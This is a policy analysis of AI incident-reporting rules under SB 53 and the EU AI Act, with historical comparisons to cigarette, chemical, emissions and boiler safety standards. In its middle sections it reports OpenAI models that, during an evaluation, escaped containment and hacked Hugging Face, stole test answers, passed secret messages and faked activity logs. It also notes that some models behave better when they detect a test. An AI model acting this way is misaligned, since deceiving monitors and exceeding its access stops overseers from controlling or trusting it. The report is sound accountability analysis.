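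| Loss of control | The developer loses control of a frontier model, and a person dies or suffers an injury | Arguably a loss of control, but no injury |
| Deception | A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

The loss-of-control category came close to applying, since a single injury, such as a broken wrist, would have been enough. At the hearing, Bauer-Kahan overstated the problem a little by describing this rule as if the threshold for catastrophic risk applied to it. But she was right that the law has "gaping holes" for serious cyberattacks that injure nobody and cost less than $1 billion.

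A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that companies aren't meant to report every cybersecurity problem under SB 53. That is reasonable if criminals steal a company's payroll records, but less convincing when the company's own models carry out the attack.

### Incidents during an evaluation

The enacted text excludes evaluations only from the deception category, and only if the evaluation is "designed to elicit this behavior". If OpenAI's models had shut down a hospital's computers and a patient had died, the company would have had to report a loss of control, even though the models were being tested at the time. KQED described the exclusion more broadly, reporting that the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running", and Mission Local also described the duty to report as limited to events outside an evaluation.

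The exclusion may not have protected OpenAI under the deception category either. OpenAI designed its test to draw out hacking, while the category is about a model deceiving its own developer. In late August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a joint report on the models' behaviour. According to Mission Local, the two organisations found that about 700 agents (running copies of the models) joined the attack, and that agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

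Faking a log looks like deception aimed at the developer's monitoring. OpenAI could answer that it had asked for sophisticated attacks and that skilled attackers hide their tracks. It could also argue that the models stole test answers, which is far from a catastrophe. But the law lists an unsupervised cyberattack and an escape from the developer's control as ways a catastrophe could happen, and these models had done both. Several experts thought the models had reached OpenAI's own Critical threshold.

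Snow testified before METR and Redwood published, so he may not have known about the faked logs. The developer's 15 days start when it discovers an incident, so new evidence could create a duty that seemed absent at first. But no official seems to have publicly explained why the deception category didn't apply. The committee's background paper summarised the duty as covering death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and left out deception.

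Members of the public can also report a critical safety incident, so Hugging Face could have filed its own report with the state. It would have had to explain why the event qualified, probably without seeing OpenAI's logs. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

Without a report, the state could still act, as the Attorney General's subpoena and lawsuit show, but OpenAI had more influence over what outsiders learned and when. METR and Redwood examined only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregular behaviour in May. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to assess its safeguards or how well it had responded. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to an earlier, undisclosed hijacking of a German website, also in May.

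Nobody outside the companies knows how many similar cases there have been. Developers have their own rules for which events to escalate, but outsiders can see little of them. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), OpenAI describes formal response plans with "escalation thresholds". The institute found no information about a Google DeepMind framework for reporting serious incidents.

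### How harm became a condition

A July 2025 draft of the Californian bill required companies to report theft of or tampering with model weights if it could lead to safety risks. On September 5, an amendment limited this to cases in which somebody had died or been injured, according to San Francisco Public Press. The Assembly privacy committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the change among several that narrowed the bill to address opposition, and describes it as limiting certain categories to events that "actually result in harm".

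It is not clear who asked for the narrower wording. Wiener's spokesperson said that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics took part in the discussions. When San Francisco Public Press asked who had made individual edits, the senator's staff said they could not answer. Companies may have wanted the narrower wording, but the public record doesn't show that a developer wrote it.

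Theft shows most clearly the problem with waiting for harm. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, explained that someone who fully controls a stolen model can train away its safeguards. If thieves took a model in March and used it in an attack in October, a report in March would give the authorities seven months to prepare. Under the final wording, the developer has no duty to report the theft until the attack injures somebody. New York's bill, as it then stood, covered events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", which could include a theft that had not yet hurt anyone.

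Requiring harm has practical advantages. Officials can confirm an injury much more easily than an increase in risk, and models misbehave so often in tests that a loose definition could bring a small state office more reports than it can handle. The Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues treats how to sort incident information as one of the main choices California faces in implementing the law. But it also describes SB 53 as a system of "trust but verify", and the state can't verify much about near misses if it learns of them only when companies choose to report them.

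Wiener's view of the law changed over the summer. In July he told KQED that he still thought it was strong, though he didn't consider the work finished. In September he told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. Wiener wrote both bills and is running for Congress, so he has an interest in saying this, but state officials agree that the law he did pass did not cover the incident.

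### OpenAI's proposed amendment

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. OpenAI was the first major AI lab to request changes to the law, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. It wanted developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for "potential serious incidents". OpenAI's definition, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, covers anything a model does that "could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise" that party's confidential information.

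This would be a real improvement, because the word "could" brings in near misses and the proposal covers models that a company has not deployed. But it fits the Hugging Face case so closely that it leaves out others. If a model broke into a water company and changed the chemical levels without taking any confidential data, it would seem to fall outside the definition, because the definition joins its two conditions with "and". A model that took over OpenAI's own network would also fall outside it, since no third party would be involved, though OpenAI separately asked for stronger protection against models that get around a company's internal security.

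The quoted wording also requires monitoring but not reporting. A developer could find a serious incident through monitoring and still have no duty to tell the state unless legislators also changed the definition of a critical safety incident.

Some of OpenAI's rivals might find even monitoring expensive. Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, said in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that new duties could create a "moat" around established companies, but that the protections might be needed anyway. OpenAI itself had warned Newsom a year earlier that large firms could absorb compliance costs while "early-stage teams often cannot".

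### Incidents, hazards and near misses

Californian law has no separate name for a near miss, but the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, calls it an AI hazard. The OECD defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident, and an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, such as an injury, damage to property or a violation of human rights.

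If OpenAI's models had reached the internet and stopped there, that would have been a hazard. Once they broke into Hugging Face and took data, it was probably an incident. The word "development" means an event can qualify even if it happens during a test. A government could use these definitions to count hazards and incidents separately, and to ask for a short notice of each hazard and a full report on each incident, though the definitions themselves impose no duties.

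*Congress moves at tech pace* describes an early version of the federal FRONTIER bill that covered some near misses and would have given developers 72 hours to report.

The EU AI Act's "serious incident" lies between the Californian and OECD terms. It covers an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
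- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A pure near miss still doesn't qualify. The Code of Practice is more specific about hacking. It gives developers who follow it five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, and its examples of such breaches include cyberattacks. The Hugging Face break-in looks reportable under that wording.

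### The EU's exemption for research

A developer could still argue that the Act didn't apply to the test. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market. The internal prototype in the Hugging Face case fits both descriptions. On this reading, OpenAI's duty to report serious incidents had not begun for that model, and would never begin if the company kept it in-house.

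The argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. If OpenAI was already selling it in Europe when the tests ran, the tests didn't take place "before" it reached the market. The exemption depends on when testing happens as well as on its purpose, so describing each new test as research would not be enough to qualify.

Another provision suggests a narrower exemption. It requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. That duty would mean little if everything a company did before release were exempt. Reading the duty as applying only to models that eventually go on sale would reconcile the two provisions, but a developer could then avoid it by never selling its most dangerous model.

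The exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", but that exclusion probably doesn't apply here, even though the models ended up on the real internet. The Act uses the phrase for trials that a company deliberately runs outside a laboratory to gather data, and OpenAI had tried to contain its models. A developer that planned a trial on real systems could therefore have more duties under the Act than one whose models escaped by accident.

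Exempt research still has to comply with other EU law, so the exemption would not make the hacking lawful. But it would affect which authority hears about an escape, and how soon. If an unreleased model damaged a hospital's records in Lyon, the hospital could call the police, but on the broad reading of the exemption the developer would not have to tell the EU's AI regulators. The developer might have to report the same damage if the model were already on sale.

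## Four industries that wrote their own safety measures

Companies that made cigarettes, chemicals, cars and steam boilers helped define how the safety of their own products was measured decades before AI developers did, so there has been time to find out how well their measures worked. Their influence varied. Boilermakers sat on the committee that wrote the boiler rules, while a government agency approved the first standard cigarette test and the tobacco companies chose the words for advertising the results.

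### Cigarettes

In the 1950s, researchers showed that smoking could cause lung cancer and that painting tobacco tar on the backs of mice gave them cancer. Health officials concluded that cigarettes with less tar would probably cause less cancer, so someone needed to measure the tar.

In 1966 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising, told manufacturers that they could state tar and nicotine figures from the Cambridge Filter Method. In this test, a machine takes a two-second puff of 35 millilitres once a minute until the cigarette has burned down to a set length. The FTC knew that people don't smoke like this. As it explained in the Federal Register (2008), no test at the time could imitate a human smoker, so it settled for a uniform one that would let people compare brands.

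The companies added terms such as "light" and "ultra low" to describe cigarettes whose machine-measured tar fell within certain ranges. The FTC never defined or approved these terms, although Philip Morris later told the Supreme Court that the agency had.

The National Cancer Institute's *Smoking and Tobacco Control Monograph No. 13* (2001) reports that machine-measured tar in American cigarettes fell by more than 60% in about 50 years. But the risk of disease from smoking didn't fall.

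The test did not account for how smokers would respond. Most were addicted to nicotine, and when a cigarette gave them less of it, they took bigger or more frequent puffs or smoked more cigarettes. Researchers call this compensation. Smoke contains tar and nicotine in a fairly fixed ratio, so smokers who compensated for the lost nicotine also took in more tar.

The design of the cigarettes made it easy for smokers to inhale more smoke than the testing machine measured. Manufacturers put tiny ventilation holes in the filter where the machine left them open but a smoker's lips or fingers could cover them. If half the air in each puff comes through the holes, the machine's 35-millilitre puff contains only 17.5 millilitres of smoke. A smoker who covers the holes and takes a 55-millilitre puff gets about three times as much.

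A newer Canadian test uses puffs of that size, takes them twice as often and blocks the filter's ventilation holes. Winnall, Haynes and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Filter Ventilation and Expanded Tobacco on the Tar, Nicotine*, ran both tests on 24 varieties of cigarette from Australian shops. The Canadian test gave tar readings 268% higher. More importantly, cigarettes with more ventilation had lower tar readings on the standard test, but ventilation made no significant difference on the Canadian one.

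The best evidence comes from measuring smokers' levels of cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine. The National Cancer Institute found little or no relationship between these levels and a cigarette's official nicotine figure. A Japanese study, *Smoking cigarettes of low nicotine yield does not reduce nicotine intake*, found a weaker form of compensation. The lightest cigarettes had one-eleventh of the labeled nicotine of the strongest group, but the people who smoked them had more than half as much cotinine in their urine. They took in less nicotine, but far more than the labels suggested. Smokers of the low-nicotine brands were also keener to quit, so the cigarettes may not explain all of the difference.

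The companies had understood compensation since at least 1961. According to the National Cancer Institute, they noticed that smokers gave up brands that really did deliver less nicotine, so they set out to design cigarettes that measured low on the machine but delivered more to a person. Internal documents describe other options, such as filters that could remove particular poisons and treatments that reduced the cancer-causing substances in smoke. But the tar figure was what smokers saw in advertisements, and companies could lower it as far as they liked with ventilation holes.

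In 2006 a federal judge found that the companies had not disclosed to health researchers or regulators "the full extent and depth" of what they knew about compensation. Outside scientists had to work it out from blood tests and death rates.

In 1994, the FTC asked the National Cancer Institute for help correcting the test, and in 1997 it proposed changes. The companies defended the existing test, while health agencies asked the FTC to wait for a broader scientific review. The FTC withdrew its guidance in November 2008, 42 years after issuing it.

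All four major American manufacturers objected. Their best argument was that smokers could not compare brands without a uniform test. Philip Morris warned of a new "tar derby", with each company choosing its own method. The FTC replied that the existing figures were "confusing at best" and that nobody knew when scientists would agree on a replacement. The FTC lacked the expertise to design one itself. It also pointed out that its advice to ignore the figures was hard to get across while advertisements implied that it endorsed them.

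### The dispute over ISO's tobacco committee

The industry had more direct influence over the international version of the test. CORESTA, a research association dominated by tobacco companies, did the technical work for ISO's tobacco committee. A Philip Morris employee estimated in a 1993 letter that about 80% of the ISO committee came from the industry.

Another Philip Morris memo, from 1993, describes how the company used this influence to get Marlboro's tar reading under a European limit. The company had learned by 1988 that the limit would be 15 milligrams per cigarette, and a Marlboro sold in Europe contained about 15.5 milligrams. It put together a team from 23 countries to standardise the test. After three years the new method gave a reading of about 14.5 milligrams, although according to the memo "no product change ever took place".

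In *The Development and Significance of Standards for Smoking-Machine Methodology*, Baker (2014) rejects the charge that the industry invented the test and altered it for its own benefit. A government agency, the FTC, specified the first standard in 1966, and CORESTA published a similar one in 1969. In 1991, after many comparisons between laboratories, ISO removed small differences between national methods that had caused measured tar to differ by about 10%. Baker adds that the standards were only ever meant for comparing cigarettes under identical conditions, and that smokers who switch to low-tar brands take in somewhat less.

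Baker is right about who came first, and there was a good scientific reason to have one method instead of several. But that doesn't answer the memo, because if reasonable methods differ by 10%, whoever chooses between them can move a cigarette from just above a 15-milligram limit to just below it. A scientifically respectable choice may still suit the company that helped to make it.

Banning a misleading word didn't solve the problem either. Australia ended the use of "light" and "mild" in 2006 through a legal settlement. Companies switched to words such as "smooth" and "fine", and kept the packet colours that smokers associated with each strength. When plain packaging removed the colours in 2012, companies put colour words in the product names. Winnall and colleagues found that "gold" cigarettes still had more ventilation than "red" ones in 2023. A new Australian law, due to take effect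 during 2025, bans those names too.

### Workplace chemicals

Since 1946, a committee of the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH) has published limits for chemicals in workplace air. Despite its name, ACGIH is a voluntary body with no formal ties to the government. It defines these limits, called threshold limit values, as levels to which "nearly all workers may be repeatedly exposed day after day without adverse effect". Like an AI developer's capability threshold, each value reduces a complicated danger to a single cutoff.

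When Congress passed a workplace safety law in 1970, almost all the advisory limits on the committee's 1968 list became enforceable in the United States. Germany, Britain, Japan and many other countries also drew on the list.

Castleman and Ziem (1988), in *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values*, examined the committee's published reasons for its limits on nearly 600 substances. For 104 of these, the committee had relied heavily on unpublished information from companies, and for 15 of the 104 it had cited nothing else. They acknowledge that other experts might have judged the importance of the information differently and drawn up a slightly different list.

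They then tried to get the evidence and mostly failed. The committee had justified its limit on zinc stearate, a powder used in making rubber, partly by stating that the industry had seen no harm in many years. The manufacturer, B.F. Goodrich, replied that there had been "no organized study" of the workers. For another chemical, DuPont supplied a study of six rats. The committee had reported that none of the rats died, but not that all six had shrunken testicles. It isn't clear whether DuPont had told the committee about this.

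In the 1970s, company employees also drafted limits for their own employers' products. A toxicologist from Dow Chemical was responsible for the limits on many of Dow's major products, and an industrial hygienist from DuPont did the same for DuPont's. The committee listed them as consultants and said they didn't officially vote.

The committee had a practical reason for involving companies. Before 1971 hardly anyone in government could inspect a factory, so companies had most of the data on what happened to workers. Herbert Stokinger, who chaired the committee, spent years asking them for more and called the chemical industry's contribution "pathetic". Even in the 1980s the committee had a budget of only $30,000 a year, most of which went on travel. Without company data, it would often have had little evidence to use.

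Vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic, shows how this dependence could weaken a limit. In 1966 the committee proposed cutting the limit from 500 parts per million (ppm) to 50. Stokinger then met 50 company representatives and heard that 50 ppm might be too low. The Dow toxicologist, Theodore Torkelson, suggested putting off the change, and the committee did so, although his own animal experiments had led him to recommend 50 ppm five years earlier. In 1971 the committee lowered the limit to 200 ppm, and Torkelson took responsibility for the substance.

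In 1974 it emerged that vinyl chloride workers had died of a rare liver cancer, and that the gas caused the same cancer in animals at 50 ppm. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US regulator, set a legal limit of 1 ppm that year. The industry met it and was soon growing again. The committee did not lower its own limit until 1977, and then only to 5 ppm. This suggests that the earlier limits were based much more on what companies were willing to do than on what they could do.

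When Hervey Elkins, a Massachusetts health official and longtime committee member, retired in 1975, he complained in writing that the industry's representatives often recommended limits well above those their companies used in their own plants.

### Limits that were not thresholds

Castleman and Ziem had shown that the process was open to bias. Roach and Rappaport (1990), in *But They Are Not Thresholds*, examined whether the limits protected people. They searched the studies the committee had cited for any that reported both how much of a chemical people had breathed and how many had suffered the effect the limit was supposed to prevent.

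Among people exposed at or below the 1976 limits, 17% had suffered that effect. Among those exposed to irritants, 93 of 174 had. The committee set its limit for butyl alcohol, a solvent, at 50 ppm, yet in a study it had cited, all ten volunteers felt pronounced throat irritation at that level and most felt some irritation at half of it. The overall share affected was similar for the 1986 limits, at 14%.

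The percentages are rough because the typical group had only about ten people, and one study of 1,182 workers exposed to the explosive tetryl accounts for nearly half of everyone in the 1976 figure. Only 4% of those workers suffered any effect. Without them the overall figure would rise to 27%, so including the study makes the limits look better.

The effects also ranged from a sore throat to changes in the bones. Stokinger defended the committee in a 1988 reply to critics, writing that in more than 40 years there had been "no instance of serious health effects" among people exposed within the limits. Some of Roach and Rappaport's findings fit that claim, since a sore throat isn't serious, but signs of bone hardening in 48 of 189 workers exposed to fluoride are harder to reconcile with it. The committee had also cut its limits for benzene and vinyl chloride many times, which it wouldn't have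 needed to do if the old limits had been safe. Elkins also replied to Castleman and Ziem, and hinted at "chicanery" by industry consultants.

The committee's definition did allow for a "small percentage" of workers to feel discomfort, and its members could argue about whether 17% was small. Their reading of the research would have been harder to explain. Roach and Rappaport compared the committee's reasoning with the original papers for 28 substances and found that, for 21 of them, the papers had reported harmful effects below the limit.

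Roach and Rappaport found that the 1976 limits had almost no relationship to how many people fell ill, but a strong one to the levels measured in the cited studies. In the 1986 data, the measured levels statistically accounted for about 61% of the variation in the limits. Roach and Rappaport concluded that the committee had mostly written down what factories were already achieving. The correlation alone doesn't prove this, since a committee that relied on good studies would also tend to set limits near the levels studied. But it is a natural explanation given that people were getting ill at those levels.

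Company data can mislead even if every figure is true. Castleman and Ziem (1994), in *American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists*, quote a 1966 DuPont memo on the importance of reporting data that the committee could use, particularly where DuPont felt that a limit was "too low". If a company submits only its reassuring results, even an honest committee will set the limit too high.

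The correction was only partial. OSHA wrote stricter rules for a few substances, including vinyl chloride, asbestos and benzene. In 1989 it tried to update the rest by adopting almost all of the committee's newer list. It left out 42 substances for which the government's own research institute had recommended limits, solely because the committee had not set any. A federal appeals court struck down the update in 1992, so for many chemicals American law went back to the limits it had copied from the voluntary committee's 1968 list, even though the committee could revise its figures every year.

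### Car emissions

The European Union used to test new cars with a procedure called the New European Driving Cycle. A driver ran the car on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed pattern of speeds and covering about 11 kilometres in 20 minutes. Governments wrote the procedure, partly through a United Nations forum in which carmakers took part. Each carmaker chose and paid the organisation that ran the test.

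The test measured fuel use, carbon dioxide and pollutants such as nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. It left out hard acceleration, air conditioning and long stretches at motorway speed. Engineers could also prepare the car for the test, for instance by fitting tyres that rolled more easily.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, compared the official figures with drivers' own fuel records. In 2001, cars used a little under 10% more fuel on the road than in the laboratory. By the mid-2010s, they used about 40% more. Suppose a carmaker cut a model's official consumption by 29% over that period, from 7.0 to 5.0 litres per 100 kilometres. Its consumption on the road would have fallen by about 8%, from about 7.6 to 7.0 litres.

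Most of this was legal, but Volkswagen broke the law. It fitted diesel cars with software that turned the pollution controls fully on when it detected a laboratory test and turned them down on the road.

The same research group paid for the study that exposed this. A team from West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars, two of them Volkswagens, and drove them on American roads. In 2014 the team reported that one of the Volkswagens emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Regulators in California and Washington pressed the company for an explanation, and in September 2015 it admitted what it had done. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and the scandal cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion.

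Since September 2017, new models in the EU have had to pass a road test with portable equipment as well as a more demanding laboratory test. The road test closed the biggest gap, because software can't easily distinguish an official drive from an ordinary one. But traffic and weather change from one drive to the next, which makes road tests less uniform. Carmakers and governments therefore had to negotiate how much more cars could emit on the road than in the laboratory, and the EU at first allowed 2.1 times as much.

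### Steam boilers

The boiler industry is the most encouraging of the four cases. In the nineteenth century, boilers powered factories, trains and ships, and they often exploded. In March 1905, one blew up in a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and 58 people died.

Massachusetts introduced rules for boilers in 1907, and other states began to write different ones. A boiler legal in one state could be illegal in the next, so manufacturers had a commercial reason to want a single code. In 1911 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers appointed a committee that included boilermakers, an insurer and engineering professors. Its code, dated 1914, came out in 1915.

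The code set a maximum working pressure for each boiler. For a cylindrical shell, the formula was essentially *P* = (*S* × *t* × *E*) / (*R* × *F*), where *S* is the strength of the steel, *t* is the thickness of the plate, *E* is the strength of the riveted joint as a fraction of the plate's strength, *R* is the radius of the shell, and *F* is a safety factor of 5. A boiler with a radius of 30 inches, made from half-inch steel plate with a strength of 55,000 pounds per square inch and joints 80% as strong as the plate, should burst at about 733 pounds per square inch. The code would therefore limit its working pressure to about 147 pounds per square inch.

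Any inspector could repeat this calculation with a ruler and a certificate from the steelworks, then test the boiler for leaks by filling it with cold water at one and a half times the permitted pressure.

The formula did not account for how a boiler was used and maintained after it was built. A well-built one could still explode if the operator let the water run low, if the plates rusted, or if somebody jammed the safety valve. States and insurers dealt with this mainly by inspecting boilers in use. In 1919 the chief inspectors of several states and cities formed a national board to make their work consistent. The gap in the measure was easy to notice because a failed boiler could demolish a building.

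Explosions became much rarer in the decades after states adopted the code. Engineers often credit the code, and it probably deserves some of the credit, since keeping weak boilers from running at high pressure would prevent explosions. Other developments may also have helped. Insurers had been inspecting boilers since the 1860s, steel became more reliable, welding later replaced rivets, and many factories got rid of their boilers when they switched to electric motors.

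States adopted the code at different times, so researchers could compare them. Suppose explosions fell from 40 a year to 20 in a state that adopted it, and from 40 to 28 over the same years in a similar state that didn't. The code would then account for at most 8 of the first state's drop of 20, and less if that state had also hired more inspectors. Without such a comparison, the fall in explosions shows that boilers got safer under the code, but not how much of the improvement the code caused.

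### The four cases compared with AI

| | Could people see the harm? | Could outsiders repeat the test? | Who paid when the measure failed? | Who could change the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | Only after decades, in death rates | Yes, but the test didn't match how people smoke | Smokers | The FTC could withdraw its approval but couldn't design a new test; industry staff filled ISO's committee |
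| Workplace chemicals | Irritation at once; cancer years later | Rarely, as much of the company data was unpublished | Workers | The committee every year; OSHA only slowly |
| Car emissions | No, exhaust looks much the same at 35 times the limit | Yes, and on the road too once portable equipment existed | People who breathed the air, and later Volkswagen | The EU and its member governments |
| Steam boilers | Immediately | Yes, with simple tools | Workers and neighbours, but also owners and insurers | The engineers' committee; states chose whether to adopt its code |

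Industry helped write each of the four measures or decide how it was used, so its involvement can't explain why boilers turned out better than cigarettes. The more important difference seems to be that a boiler owner who trusted a bad formula could lose the factory, and an insurer would have to pay for it. A cigarette company whose "light" brand was as deadly as the others lost nothing for decades, and may have kept customers who would otherwise have quit. Four cases can't prove this, especially since they were chosen for being well known.

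Some of these problems have close parallels in AI. A developer can train a model against a fixed test, much as cigarette makers designed filters for a fixed machine. Volkswagen's software cut emissions when it detected a laboratory test, and evaluators already worry that AI models also behave better when they detect a test, though a model might learn to do this without anyone intending it. "Safer than its predecessor" can mislead as "light" did if it only means a lower score on one set of tests. And when Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, readers were left in much the same position as the scientists who asked for the data on zinc stearate, except that METR had at least seen the evidence.

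The comparison with tobacco is unfair to AI developers in other ways. Cigarette companies denied or played down the dangers of their product, while several AI companies warn about theirs and publish embarrassing results. A court found that tobacco companies had hidden what they knew, but California's lawsuit against OpenAI only alleges that the company misled the public.

The FTC's guidance on the cigarette test stood for 42 years, whereas Anthropic has revised its safety policy several times in a single year. Frequent revision lets a developer fix a bad definition quickly, but outsiders may not have time to discover that a definition is bad before the developer replaces it.

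The biggest difference from AI is how people found the mistakes. In all four industries, they could eventually compare the official measure with something outside it, such as cotinine in urine, sick workers, exhaust on a real road or a ruined factory. Millions of people smoked "light" cigarettes before scientists were sure that the tar figures were misleading. AI developers could make similar comparisons for everyday harms. If a chatbot gives wrong painkiller doses, poison centres and hospitals will see some of the victims, and researchers could check whether chatbots with better safety scores send fewer people there. They can't do that for an engineered epidemic, because a test of whether a model could help start one has to be right before there are any cases to count.

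## Whether developer-written definitions weaken accountability

When nobody can check a definition against real casualties, it matters more who wrote it and who can change it. Much of the wording in public rules on AI first appeared in company documents, and companies have also helped draft some of the rules.

### From company policies to public rules

Company safety policies came before the laws that now require them. Anthropic published its first in September 2023. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, from that autumn, describes how Britain encouraged leading developers to publish their policies before the AI Safety Summit it hosted in November. No law set out what such a policy should contain, so each company decided for itself.

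Two years later, California made the practice a legal duty with SB 53. In a letter of support reproduced in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis, Anthropic argued that the bill would "formalize practices" that the company and many of its rivals already followed. The bill's text fits that description. A developer can meet its duty to report on a new model by putting the information in a system card, and its safety framework must cover how the developer uses "industry-consensus best practices" as well as national and international standards.

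New York's legislature had by then passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, which also required a safety framework, and the EU's Code of Practice calls for one too. The resemblance is sensible because the companies had the only working examples, and a legislature that copies an existing practice at least knows that someone can follow it.

In Europe the companies also had a formal role in drafting the Code. More than a thousand participants contributed over nine months, under independent chairs. But *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the AI Act gives developers of general-purpose models the leading role in the drafting and everyone else a supporting role. Near the end of the process, critics complained that several American companies had privileged access. Oueslati was one of those critics, so the paper isn't independent confirmation of the complaint.

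The finished Code leaves many definitions to the companies. They must choose and justify evaluation methods and safeguards that are "appropriate" or "state of the art", but the Code doesn't prescribe particular ones. Martino Lena similarly argues that a developer has to justify the level of risk it considers acceptable, but has a good deal of freedom over what counts as an adequate justification.

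JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, writes the detailed definitions for AI systems in high-risk uses, such as deciding who gets into a school. Gardhouse and colleagues describe its membership as largely from industry, though they give no count. Academics and civil society groups may join, but many lack the money or don't know that they can. The accuracy standard that Gardhouse and colleagues describe specifies how to measure accuracy but not what score a system must reach. The committee's work is also late, which was a key reason the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, giving companies more time.

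Britain has no law on frontier AI, so industry practice has even more influence there. The AI Security Institute writes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It wants to contribute to an industry-wide effort, and the resulting best practice could later inform formal standards. Developers have their own proposals for such standards. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (September 2026) calls for common measurements and common incident-reporting protocols. A definition could therefore start inside a company, become best practice and end up in an official standard without any legislature voting on it.

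### The September 2025 amendments to SB 53

California's legislature did vote, and its records show how much the wording changed beforehand. The Assembly committee analysed the bill in July 2025 and again on September 11, six days after the bill was heavily amended. The July column below includes changes the committee itself proposed that month.

| | July 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Casualties in a catastrophic risk | More than 100 people | More than 50 people |
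| What counts as one event | A "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | A single incident |
| Cyberattacks | The model can carry out an attack or assist in one | The model carries out an attack with no meaningful human oversight |
| What a developer must publish about outside testers | How long and how much access they had, whether they were independent, and what limits applied to their work and to what they could disclose | How far they were involved |
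| Who can change which developers the law covers | The Attorney General, by regulation | The legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030, to check developers against their own protocols | None |

These changes would have mattered in several of the cases above. If one group had planned the ten attacks with 45 deaths each, the July wording would clearly have treated them as one scheme with 450 deaths. It would also have covered a hacker who directed a model step by step through an attack on a hospital network, if the attack threatened enough people. It might also have made the Hugging Face break-in reportable, because a loss of control that caused financial or property damage qualified even if nobody was hurt.

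The committee wrote that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Besides the changes in the table, they:

- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- raised the revenue at which the stricter duties begin from $100 million a year to $500 million;
- excused false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith;
- removed contractors from the protections for whistleblowers, which left outside red teamers and auditors without them;
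- barred local governments from regulating frontier models.

For a company with $500 million in revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation fell from 2% of a year's revenue to 0.2%. But the casualty threshold also halved, which worked against developers by bringing smaller disasters within the definition.

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. In September, three other business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, still wanted further amendments. Anthropic supported the bill, as did unions, AI safety organisations and other advocacy groups. San Francisco Public Press reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the law. The committee's account supports this general claim but does not link any particular edit to lobbying.

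### The argument in four steps

The case against developer-written definitions can be set out as follows:

1. A test measures only what its definitions pick out.
2. Developers write many of the definitions that public rules adopt.
3. Developers gain from narrow definitions.
4. Nobody with power reliably corrects those definitions.

If all four statements are true, safety evaluations will tend to understate what developers should answer for.

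A test measures only what its definitions cover. The invented company's 38 harmful answers did not appear in its system card because the pass rule didn't count them. A red team that can test whatever it chooses may notice problems nobody defined in advance, but someone still has to decide whether to report them.

### Who writes the definitions

Developers didn't write all the terms in use. METR, under its earlier name ARC Evals, helped develop the idea of a responsible scaling policy and promoted the term in 2023. SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations had already appeared in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. After the veto, Newsom appointed a working group led by two academics and the president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The group advised legislators to focus on marginal risk, so outsiders can also recommend an idea that suits developers.

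Governments have also begun to write guidance on testing. An international network completed its first guidance in July 2026, and the AI Security Institute lists ten members of the network, including Kenya, Singapore and the United States. The guidance covers how to run an evaluation, so a developer could follow all of it and still choose for itself which result would be unacceptable.

SB 53 also splits the definitions between legislators and developers. Legislators defined a frontier model, a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident. The developer defines the capability thresholds and decides which safeguards are enough. It also decides when a change to a model is substantial enough to require a new report, a judgement similar to the one Google made about Deep Think. A developer's definitions therefore affect test results more directly than the legislature's do.

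Even when legislators write a definition, companies are usually the first to apply it. Under the EU AI Act, companies normally decide for themselves whether their systems are high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a 2023 AppliedAI Initiative study in which experts examined 106 uses of AI under a draft of the Act and could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of them. A company that is unsure how to classify its system has a financial reason to choose the category with fewer duties.

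The claim that developers write many of the definitions is therefore roughly right for operational definitions, the rules testers use to decide what to count, but it overstates developers' role in defining the main legal terms.

### Whether narrow definitions pay

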